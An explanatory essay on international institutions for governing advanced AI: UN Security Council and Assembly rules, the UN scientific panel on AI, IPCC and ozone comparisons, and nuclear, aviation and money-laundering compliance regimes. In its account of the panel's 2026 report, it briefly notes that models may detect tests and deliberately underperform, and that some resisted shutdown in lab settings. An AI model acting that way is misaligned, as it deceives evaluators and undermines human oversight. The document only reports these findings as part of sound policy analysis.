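# Choosing an International Venue for Governing Advanced AI

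## What is an institutional venue, and which ones are open to AI?

The international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt by governments to jointly manage a technology that crosses their borders. They try to agree on what AI can do, write common standards, share warnings and restrain one another where they see a danger. Most of this effort is recent. The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich states, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, had agreed on principles for AI by 2021, but the diplomacy sped up in the autumn of 2023. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), China's president announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that October, the G7 group of large industrial democracies soon published principles for AI developers, and Britain hosted the first AI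 Safety Summit in November. Governments now have many forums for dealing with AI, and they disagree about which forum should do what.

The disagreement is mostly about advanced AI, also called frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them. An agent is a system that carries out tasks in many steps with little supervision. A program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays does not count, however good it gets. The threshold for advanced AI rises as models improve, and no treaty defines it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a US executive order of June 2026 that set up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models".

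A venue is an international body or process in which governments or experts discuss, assess or decide an issue. It may be a permanent organisation, a two-day meeting, or talks between officials from two countries. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers much of this range, from treaty-based organisations such as the World Trade Organization to informal groups of states such as the G7. It also counts forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions.

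### Five features

Venues differ in their mandate, their members, their decision rule, their access to information and the consequences they can impose.

A mandate is the written statement of what a body may deal with and what it may do. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, created two bodies for AI: the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting open to all member states. Their founding text, the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both to the non-military domain. The Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* covers only military AI. If a bank and an air force run the same underlying model, the two uses therefore fall under separate processes, and neither process has a mandate to consider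 both.

Membership determines whose knowledge a body can draw on and whose consent it needs. Members are usually states, though the Panel consists of individuals who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two of the same nationality or employer. According to the Carnegie Endowment, some parts of AI cooperation need nearly everyone to take part, while others may be feasible only in a small coalition whose members share aims, have relevant AI capabilities or can move faster. However, a small coalition cannot constrain those who stay outside it.

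The decision rule may be a majority, a consensus that any participant can break, or a majority subject to veto. Some venues have no decision rule because they make no decisions. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Global Dialogue calls it "not a negotiating forum". Each session ends with a summary that its two co-chairs write on their own authority. The UN presents this as deliberate, since countries can take part on an equal footing when they are not bargaining over a text. It also means that governments make no commitments at the sessions.

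Access to information matters more for AI than for many older subjects because private companies hold most of it. *International AI Institutions* reports an argument by Bak-Coleman and others that a scientific body on digital technology would have a harder time than its climate counterpart, whose researchers work with rich data and well-understood mechanisms. Under Resolution 79/325, which founded the Panel, the Panel's task is to synthesise existing research. It may consult outside experts informally, but it has no right to test models or demand company records. National governments have more access. According to Tanner and colleagues, the June 2026 order lets American developers voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing office, also has evaluation agreements with five companies,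 including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Consequences are whatever a body can do to a state that ignores it. They range from armed force to criticism in a report. A body with no sanctions of its own may still have some influence through referral, which means formally passing a case to another body that has them.

### Four kinds of venue

A scientific panel assesses evidence and reports on it but makes no rules. The commonly cited model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. *International AI Institutions* gives its motto as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive".

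A technical agency is a standing body that sets standards, audits states or inspects facilities in one field, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which governments founded in 1944. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) credits ICAO with replacing a patchwork of national rules and helping to lower accident rates. Advanced AI has no such agency, though in 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the UN Secretary-General supported the idea.

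Security forums exist to prevent conflict or threats to states. The best known is the UN Security Council, but a crisis hotline between two governments also counts. General political forums take up almost any subject and produce at most recommendations or declarations. The largest is the UN General Assembly.

### How the Security Council votes, and what it can order

The UN Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, any nine members can carry a procedural decision. Every other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". This phrase gives each permanent member a veto, so one of them can defeat such a proposal by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members vote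 in favour.

An abstention by a permanent member does not count as a veto. In 2020 the Council adopted resolution 2504 with only one permanent member voting yes and the other four abstaining, a case discussed in *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement will sit on the Security Council in 2022*, a commentary on Council procedure. The elected members also have some blocking power. A proposal needs nine votes, so even if all five permanent members agree, they need four more, and any seven members can block a proposal by withholding their votes.

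No other UN body has the powers that the Security Council can exercise with nine votes. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all member states agree to carry out its decisions, including states that had no vote. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If it finds one, Article 41 allows it to order measures short of force, such as cutting economic relations, communications or diplomatic ties. If it considers those measures inadequate, Article 42 allows it to take action by air, sea or land forces.

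Article 39 doesn't restrict a "threat to the peace" to armies or weapons, so a Council that judged an AI system to be such a threat could in principle order every state to stop selling chips to whoever ran it. But a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain only on decisions about peaceful settlement, under Chapter VI and one paragraph of Article 52, and enforcement falls under Chapter VII. This is the main obstacle to governing advanced AI through the Council, because the states with the most advanced AI have vetoes. The United States has about 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%, according to the Panel's figures as reported by Tanner and colleagues.

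The Assembly, by contrast, has the widest agenda but little power to compel. It may discuss anything within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations. Decisions on important questions, including recommendations on peace and security, need two thirds of the members present and voting; other decisions need a simple majority. The Assembly must refer security questions that call for action to the Council, and it may not make recommendations on a dispute that the Council is handling unless the Council asks. However, it controls the UN's budget and can create new bodies, as it did with the Panel.

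### The bodies active on AI in December 2026

| Body | Mandate | Members | Decision rule | Access to information | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Council | International peace and security | 15 states: 5 permanent, 10 elected | Nine votes and no veto; any nine on procedure | May investigate disputes and situations that could lead to friction | Binding decisions, sanctions, armed force |
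| The Assembly | Any matter within the UN Charter | All 193 UN member states | One vote each; two thirds on important questions | Reports from UN bodies; studies it initiates | Recommendations; control of the UN budget |
| The Panel | Evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, outside the military domain | 40 experts, appointed for three years | None laid down for its findings | Existing research; informal talks with outside experts | None; a yearly report without prescriptions |
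| Global Dialogue | Discussion of AI governance, outside the military domain | Open to all UN member states, companies, academics and civil society | None; co-chairs write a summary | The Panel's report; written submissions | None |
| OECD | Economic and social policy, including its AI Principles | Mostly high-income states | Consensus | Data and reports from members | Non-binding principles; peer pressure |
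| G20 | Economic cooperation | 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union | Consensus, without a founding treaty | What members choose to bring | Political declarations |
| AI summit series | Set by each host | Governments and companies that the host invites | Each government decides whether to sign | Expert reports that the summits commission | Voluntary commitments |
| Network of national AI institutes | Science of measuring and evaluating advanced AI | Institutes and offices of nine countries and the European Union | Agreement among members | Members' own testing | Best-practice guidance |

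Only the Council can compel states, while the other seven rely on persuasion and differ in whom they try to persuade and the means they use.

The Global Dialogue has the broadest attendance. The United Nations counted delegations from 163 countries at its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, and organisations and individuals sent 1,532 written submissions beforehand. The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs have a slightly stronger brief. The UN General Assembly told them to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which is closer to negotiation than anything in Geneva. Both the Dialogue and the Panel are provisional, and the Assembly can decide whether to continue them at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. It asked the UN Secretariat to support them from existing resources, supplemented by voluntary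 contributions.

*International AI Institutions* classes the OECD and the G20 as governance "clubs", which can often set policy faster because their members already agree on a good deal. That description fits the OECD better than the G20, whose members include the United States, China and Russia. The summit series is looser than either, with no charter or fixed membership, and each host picks its own theme. Britain's 2023 meeting was about safety, and the twenty-eight participating countries commissioned an expert report on the state of the science. The later summits in Paris and India were named for "action" and "impact".

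The network of AI safety institutes has changed its name, and many documents still use the old one. Ten institutes and government offices launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its mission statement commits it to helping governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggesting ways to reduce them (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a re-focus that reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

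The network's output, which is technical, is better evidence of its purpose than its new name. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, describes the members' first joint guidance, which they completed in time for a July meeting in Seoul. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, how to make two laboratories' results comparable and how to draw out the most a model can do. This is useful to anyone who wants to know whether a model is dangerous, but it doesn't commit any government to act on the answer. China, which has the second-largest share of AI computing power, is not a member.

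Other venues are forming separately around China and the United States. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. The United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding arrangement on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after its June summit, according to Tanner and colleagues. Any two governments can also talk directly to each other.

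### Classes of risk

People who argue for a venue usually have a particular danger in mind. The Carnegie Endowment listed twelve in 2024, and they fit fairly well into five classes.

Misuse is intentional harm that AI makes easier to cause or larger, such as a criminal group's cyberattack, a home-made biological weapon or a disinformation campaign.

Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The Carnegie list includes an extreme form, a "superintelligence" acting against the interests of its creators, but the term also covers an agent that escapes its limits during a single task. In its 2026 report, the Panel said that agents' capacity on software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind.

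Military use covers what armed forces deliberately do with AI. This includes autonomous weapons and the effects of AI on nuclear deterrence and on the chance of war between major powers.

Most social and economic harm is unintended. Workers lose jobs, automated decisions discriminate, companies intrude on privacy and inequality widens. The Panel has also documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots that flatter their users.

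Concentration of power occurs when so few actors control AI, or use it to control people, that the usual checks on companies and governments stop working. Mass surveillance by an authoritarian state is one example. Another, potentially, is that two countries together hold nine tenths of the computing power of the largest machines. According to the Panel, the AI divide comes from unequal ability to influence how the technology develops as well as unequal access to it.

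These classes describe causes, and one event can fit several of them. Suppose an AI agent shuts down part of a power grid. This is misuse if a gang directed the agent, military use if a foreign army did, and loss of control if nobody did. Investigators may not know which it is for the first hours or weeks, so they may not know whose mandate covers it.

### Regime complex, forum shopping and securitization

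Raustiala and Victor, in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), introduced the term regime complex for a set of "partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". They studied the ownership of seeds and plant genes, which was covered by five sets of international arrangements, including a treaty on plant breeders' rights, the World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property and the Convention on Biological Diversity. Different groups of states had negotiated these at different times, and nobody had settled which prevailed in a conflict. Raustiala and Victor expected such a system to produce inconsistent rules, and expected governments to use broad wording to avoid the conflicts and work out its meaning later, in practice. The Carnegie Endowment applied the idea to AI in 2024. The main advantage it found in the arrangement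 was that work can go ahead on several fronts without waiting for a treaty, but it also found a risk of gaps and duplication.

Forum shopping means choosing the body most likely to give the result one wants. Lawyers used the term for litigants who pick a friendly court, and political scientists later applied it to states. In *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, Busch (2007) studied governments that could bring a trade complaint before a regional body, before the World Trade Organization or not at all. He argued that they consider where a precedent would help them later, as well as the ruling itself. In *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, Alter and Meunier (2007) separate forum shopping, which seeks a favourable decision from an existing body, from regime shifting, which uses one body to change the rules in another. Developing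 countries shifted regimes when they took disputes over patents to the World Health Organization and then used its statements on public health when they returned to trade talks. Neither practice is improper in itself, and both weak and strong states use them.

Securitization is presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) treated the word "security" as a speech act, meaning that saying it does something, as making a promise does. An official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means will stop it. Wæver's 1998 book with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde, summarised in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), extended the analysis from military matters to environmental, economic, societal and political ones. Securitization succeeds only if an audience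 accepts the claim. Wæver doubted that securitizing an issue always helps, because security language brings with it the habits of defence and a leading role for the state. A minister who calls loss of control over AI a threat to national survival is securitizing AI, whether or not the threat is real.

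## What can a scientific panel do for AI governance?

Whether a threat is real is partly a question of evidence, which a scientific panel can examine. Governments that agree on little else can sometimes agree on who should do this. Panel members usually review published research rather than run new experiments. They judge how far to trust each claim and write an assessment of what researchers know, what they dispute and what nobody has studied. The assessment's value depends a good deal on who controlled each stage of the writing.

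### How experts make an assessment

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has the most elaborate procedure, and people who design bodies for AI tend to start from it. Under rules that the IPCC adopted in 1999 and has since amended several times (IPCC, 2013), a report begins with a scoping meeting that drafts an outline. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected officers nominate the participants. Member governments then decide whether they want the report and what it should cover, and politics influences this decision. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, reports that delegates have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel" in an outline because oil-producing countries wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change.

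Governments also nominate authors, but the elected officers choose them, both from the nominations and from other experts whose publications they know. The officers have to aim for a range of scientific views and regions, with at least one author from a developing country and normally two or more.

The authors then draft the chapters on their own. They rely mainly on peer-reviewed research, and they must describe any dissenting view that has significant support, including the arguments for it. They express uncertainty in fixed terms, based on the strength of the evidence and how far experts agree. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%. Outside experts normally get eight weeks to comment on the first draft, and governments and experts get at least eight weeks to comment on the second. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses, so readers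 can check who asked for which changes. The process is slow, with a full cycle of reports taking five to seven years.

### Who approves the text

Governments endorse the parts of an IPCC report in different ways. They "accept" the long chapters, which means they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but haven't debated the wording. They "approve" the Summary for Policymakers, the part most people read, after their delegates go through it line by line with the authors until nobody objects. Authors may then change the chapters to make them consistent with the summary, but they must identify those changes in writing (IPCC, 2024).

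Approval takes about a week, or two when delegates meet online. De Pryck, who observed IPCC plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022, describes how the panel handles disputes over a sentence. The chair may send the people who disagree to an informal "huddle" at the back of the room, or to a contact group with one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. If they still can't agree, the IPCC can record the dispute in a footnote or in the minutes, or governments can agree to delete the passage. The report's authors have leverage too, because changing a statement without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. Governments once nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, but became more cooperative when its authors threatened to resign.

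Governments have trouble disowning a text they have approved. Negotiators in the UN climate talks generally expect that nobody will reopen an approved statement, and campaigners have used the summaries as evidence in court. De Pryck also found that most government comments make the text clearer, and that some provide a needed reality check.

The statements lost are mostly about who is responsible or whether a policy worked. In the Fifth Assessment, conflicts arose over a graph that grouped emissions by countries' income and a paragraph on the effectiveness of the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty. Both were relevant to negotiations then under way. Some authors complained that they had written a summary *by* policymakers. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi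 Arabia, weakened the message of the Sixth Assessment's final summary.

Experts who approve their own report can work much faster than those who need governments' approval, and they can describe a government without its permission. The members of the UN's AI panel alone decided what went into its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which they completed about three months after their first meeting. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The drawback is that a minister who dislikes a finding can truthfully reply that no government agreed to it.

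Even without governments, a panel is pulled towards compromise. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Panel, told reporters that they were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, according to the United Nations transcript of the briefing.

A government can approve a scientific panel's summary without supporting all of the panel's findings. After approving the summary of the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States stated in the minutes that approval did not mean endorsement of all the findings. At that year's climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a decision to "welcome" the report.

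### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Even careful assessments often change nothing. *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) draws on years of case studies to explain why some have influence and others don't. It finds that an assessment is most likely to matter when its audience considers it salient, credible and legitimate. A salient assessment bears on a decision the audience faces, at a time when the audience can use it. A credible assessment has technically adequate evidence and arguments. A legitimate assessment is produced by people who are unbiased, respect differing values and treat opposing interests fairly.

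All of these are judgements by an audience, so a report that is credible in Geneva can be suspect in Washington. Improving one can also weaken another. Line-by-line approval makes a summary more legitimate to governments, but it may make the summary less credible to scientists who see what the delegates removed. Choosing the members of an AI panel involves the same trade-off. The Panel has 40 people from 37 countries, which helps its standing in the UN General Assembly. A panel of the 40 most-cited machine-learning researchers might impress specialists more, but most of them would come from a handful of countries, which could weaken its standing with the others.

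The finding comes from case studies, most of them environmental, so it is more useful for diagnosing a failed assessment than for predicting a successful one. But it explains why good science isn't enough. Salience is probably the element that designers most easily neglect, and it requires a decision for the assessment to inform.

### Ozone and climate

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has such a decision built in. Article 6 requires the parties to reassess their controls at least every four years and to convene expert panels at least a year before each reassessment. Three panels now cover the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and technology and economics. The third examines what substitutes exist and what they cost.

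Article 2 then gives the parties a quick way to act. They can "adjust" the timetable for any chemical that the treaty already controls. They try for consensus first. If that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice, without ratification. (Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.)

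The parties have used this power repeatedly. The original treaty would only have halved the consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals depleting the ozone layer, by the end of the century. In 1990, after the first round of assessments, governments agreed to end it by 2000. In 1992, after the next round, developed countries moved their deadline to 1996.

IPCC reports feed into the global stocktake, a review held every five years under the 2015 Paris Agreement, but each government then sets its own target. De Pryck notes that negotiators struggle even to agree on which IPCC conclusions matter most for their talks.

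The ozone treaty succeeded partly because of its procedure and partly because a small number of companies made most CFCs and could develop and sell substitutes. Cutting fossil fuels, by contrast, affects almost every industry. Advanced AI resembles the ozone case in that few companies build it, and the climate case in that those companies have no equally profitable substitute to sell. Even so, comparing ozone and climate helps separate the quality of a panel's work from whether there is a rule about what happens after it reports.

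### The UN's scientific panel on AI

Governments committed to the Panel in September 2024, in a UN agreement called the Global Digital Compact. The UN General Assembly adopted the Panel's founding text, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under that resolution, the Secretary-General ran an open call with published criteria and recommended 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and UN employees were ineligible. The Assembly also required two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that there were more than 2,600 candidates, or about 65 per seat.

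The easy agreement of August had ended by February 2026, when the United States requested a recorded vote in the Assembly and opposed the list. The Assembly approved it 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay also voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 members did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, Newsday reported.

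The US delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In this view, the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. The Panel cannot regulate anything, so the objection makes most sense as a worry about what a UN process on AI might lead to. Despite the objection, the Panel has two members from the United States and two from China.

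Other governments had narrower complaints and requests. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, whom it accused of close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. China asked the Panel to make capacity-building a core issue. Britain urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. This was sensible, because the IPCC's rules took decades to refine and the Panel was about to write its first report with almost none.

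The members first met in March, met in person once for three days and online more than 60 times, and released the preliminary report on 1 July. In it, the Panel mainly warns that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in sixteen months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The tests were also becoming less trustworthy, because models may detect that they are being tested and perform worse on purpose. In laboratory settings, some models violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel found no scientific guarantee that an AI agent will follow its instructions.

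Other findings concern who benefits from AI and who is harmed by it. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025, and 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. AI serves most of the world's 7,000 languages poorly or not at all. One machine translation into Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

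Where studies conflict, the Panel reported the disagreement. For example, it cited a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, alongside Danish data that showed almost no effect. The Panel also listed questions it could not yet answer confidently. One is how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic. Another is whether existing governance measures work, since there are more than 40 types and their real-world effects are rarely assessed.

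Some errors in the report reflect the haste with which it was written. According to the summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but no country is given. The economics chapter puts the figure at roughly 60%, measured from 1940 in the United States. This error changes no conclusion, but two rounds of outside review are meant to catch such mistakes. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027, and according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report will inform the Global Dialogue's session in May 2027.

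### The International AI Safety Report

Another international group assessed AI before the Panel did. Governments at Britain's 2023 summit commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Its first full edition came out in January 2025, after an interim version titled *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026.

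It is produced more like an academic review than a UN process. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, leads a writing team of over 30 people with full discretion over the content. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers, who give technical feedback but do not approve the text. Companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, also review drafts. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, supply the staff.

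For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable models, partly to complement the Panel. The narrower scope allows more of the detail that matters to a regulator. In 2025, for instance, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks, and most of these frameworks were voluntary.

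A government that wants to know about dangerous capabilities will probably get more from the Safety Report, and one that wants to know about languages, schools or jobs in poor countries will get more from the Panel. But agreement between the Safety Report and the Panel is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Bengio co-chairs the Panel and two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on it.

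The Safety Report's lighter format did not secure lasting US support either. China, the European Union and the UN all nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, but the United States did not, although it had backed the 2025 edition.

### Dependence on what companies disclose

Private companies hold most of the information about advanced AI. According to the Panel's United Nations report, developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly receive the results that developers choose to share, despite some legal duties to disclose. The companies also define the level of risk at which they will hold a model back. Some promising checks, such as reading a model's internal activations for signs of dishonesty, require access that outsiders seldom get. A panel that only synthesises existing research could end up repeating company claims under the UN's name.

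Panel members can draw on other sources, such as academic tests of publicly available models and the databases of AI incidents kept by the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They can also report their lack of access as a finding, as they have already done, which gives a government that wants a disclosure law something to cite.

Companies held much of the knowledge about substitutes for CFCs, so the ozone treaty's technology panel recruited their engineers to work beside officials and academics. Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) credits this arrangement with much of the treaty's progress. But those companies could hope to sell the substitutes. An AI developer that reveals a dangerous capability mostly invites restrictions on its own product, so both the company and its engineers have less reason to share what they know. A panel therefore still can't rely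 on developers to tell it about unreleased models, which are often the ones a government most needs to know about.

### Evidence that comes too late

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. An annual report is quick by the IPCC's standards, but not quick enough to keep up with AI. The Panel's July report used figures up to May, and Ressa said at the launch that May already felt like a while ago.

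Publishing more often helps a little. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management three months before the full Safety Report appeared. The Panel can issue thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary, and plans to do so as pressing issues arise.

Governments can act before the evidence is conclusive. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, six months before a major scientific review concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the ozone hole over Antarctica. They agreed on moderate cuts and set a date to revisit the question. A scientific panel can inform this kind of agreement even when its findings are uncertain, as long as it is clear about how uncertain they are.

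This works when governments can make up for a cautious start by tightening the rules later, which some decisions about AI don't allow. The Panel points out that once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the copies. If the model turns out to be dangerous, next year's assessment can report the harm, but it will come too late for governments to stop the release.

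### Findings that bind nobody

At the launch, a reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations were not the Panel's role, and that making them would politicise its work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it made no prescriptions, though a sceptic could fairly ask what governments there would use it for.

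The ozone panels' findings bind nobody either. They have influence because a treaty puts them before governments on a fixed date and gives those governments the power to act on them. The Panel reports to the Global Dialogue, which had no authority to prescribe anything, although Ressa told the same briefing that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". The Panel is weak here mostly because it has no decision-maker to report to, and different authors or a bolder text would not fix that.

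Non-binding findings may still have some effect. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so a free and reasonably independent assessment gives their officials a basis for questioning what a company or a larger government tells them. The Panel has existed for less than a year, so we don't know how many will use it that way. Governments could also supply the missing rule themselves, since nothing in resolution 79/325 stops a group of states from agreeing to review their own AI rules each time the Panel reports.

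## What can a technical agency do that a scientific panel cannot?

Unlike the Panel, a technical agency can check what its member governments tell it and report on whether each one is keeping the rules. Members agree in advance to open their accounts, facilities or laws to outside reviewers.

Technical agencies check compliance in two ways. Nuclear inspectors visit the plant and count the material. In aviation, shipping and banking, international reviewers mostly examine the governments responsible for regulating companies, rather than the companies themselves. Several of the more detailed proposals for AI follow this second model, although the phrase people remember is "an IAEA for AI."

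### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), every party without nuclear weapons must accept the agency's safeguards on all its nuclear material. Safeguards are meant only to detect in good time whether a state has diverted material that could go into a bomb.

The state begins by declaring its nuclear material and the design of each facility. After that, operators record everything that enters and leaves, and they take a full inventory, usually once a year. The accounts should balance:

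*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

If a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of nuclear material, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should have 1,050 kg left. If the inventory shows 1,047 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. A thief may have taken them, but they may also be stuck in the pipes, or the scale may be imprecise, so inspectors compare the gap with the known measurement error. They also compare it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium.

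Accounting has limits at large plants. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore weigh items and take samples themselves, and they leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved anything between visits.

Routine nuclear inspections cover material that a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while its declared material passed inspection. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and lets them take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work.

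Each year the International Atomic Energy Agency draws a conclusion about each state's nuclear material. If the state has an Additional Protocol in force, the agency may conclude that all of the material remained in peaceful use. Otherwise, it can usually conclude this only about the material the state declared. If a state doesn't cooperate or its accounts don't add up, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can find the state in non-compliance and refer the case to the UN Security Council.

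The NPT doesn't require the five nuclear-armed states it recognises to accept safeguards, although each has voluntarily opened some civilian sites. An AI agency, by contrast, would have to start with the United States and China, whose position in AI is most like that of the exempt nuclear states.

### Auditing the regulator

ICAO sets standards for civil aviation, and each government writes them into its own law. Since 1999 it has also audited governments. Its auditors check whether a country has aviation legislation, a regulator with enough qualified staff and a working licensing system, and whether it routinely fixes the problems its own inspectors find. They don't certify aircraft or airlines.

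The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits national aviation regulators but cannot ground airlines, so penalties come from other governments. In 2015 its auditors found that Thailand's regulator had not properly checked the airlines it licensed. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and in June ICAO published a "red flag" warning. In December the US aviation regulator downgraded Thailand, barring Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in 2017.

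The International Maritime Organization has run compulsory audits of its member states since 2016, but a ship's owner is more likely to worry about port inspectors, who can detain an unsafe vessel wherever it is registered. Governments introduced these port checks because owners can register ships in countries with lax supervision. An AI company might similarly place its data centres in such countries.

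An audit of a regulator can miss a dangerous product. The United States scored well above average in ICAO's audits, yet its regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. The regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. Government AI testers are in a similar position when they rely on developers' own results.

### South Africa on the grey list

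The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, puts more economic pressure on states than ICAO or the IMO does. Trager (2026), in a *Foreign Affairs* article of 3 December, notes that the FATF began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 declaration, not a treaty. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

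Reviewers from other countries and international bodies assess each jurisdiction against FATF's 40 recommendations. They rate whether the right laws exist and, separately, whether those laws work in practice. FATF added the ratings for how well laws work in 2013 because a country could have excellent laws and almost no prosecutions.

South Africa shows how long the process takes. A team led by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) visited in late 2019. In a report published in October 2021, the team found the country deficient on 20 of the 40 recommendations and weak at enforcing the laws it had. South Africa then had a year under observation, and it amended several laws in December 2022. These changes were not enough, and in February 2023 FATF put it on the grey list, which names countries that have serious deficiencies and have agreed to a plan to fix them. South Africa's plan had 22 items,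 many of which required evidence of results, such as more investigations of serious money laundering. FATF removed the country from the list in October 2025, after another visit.

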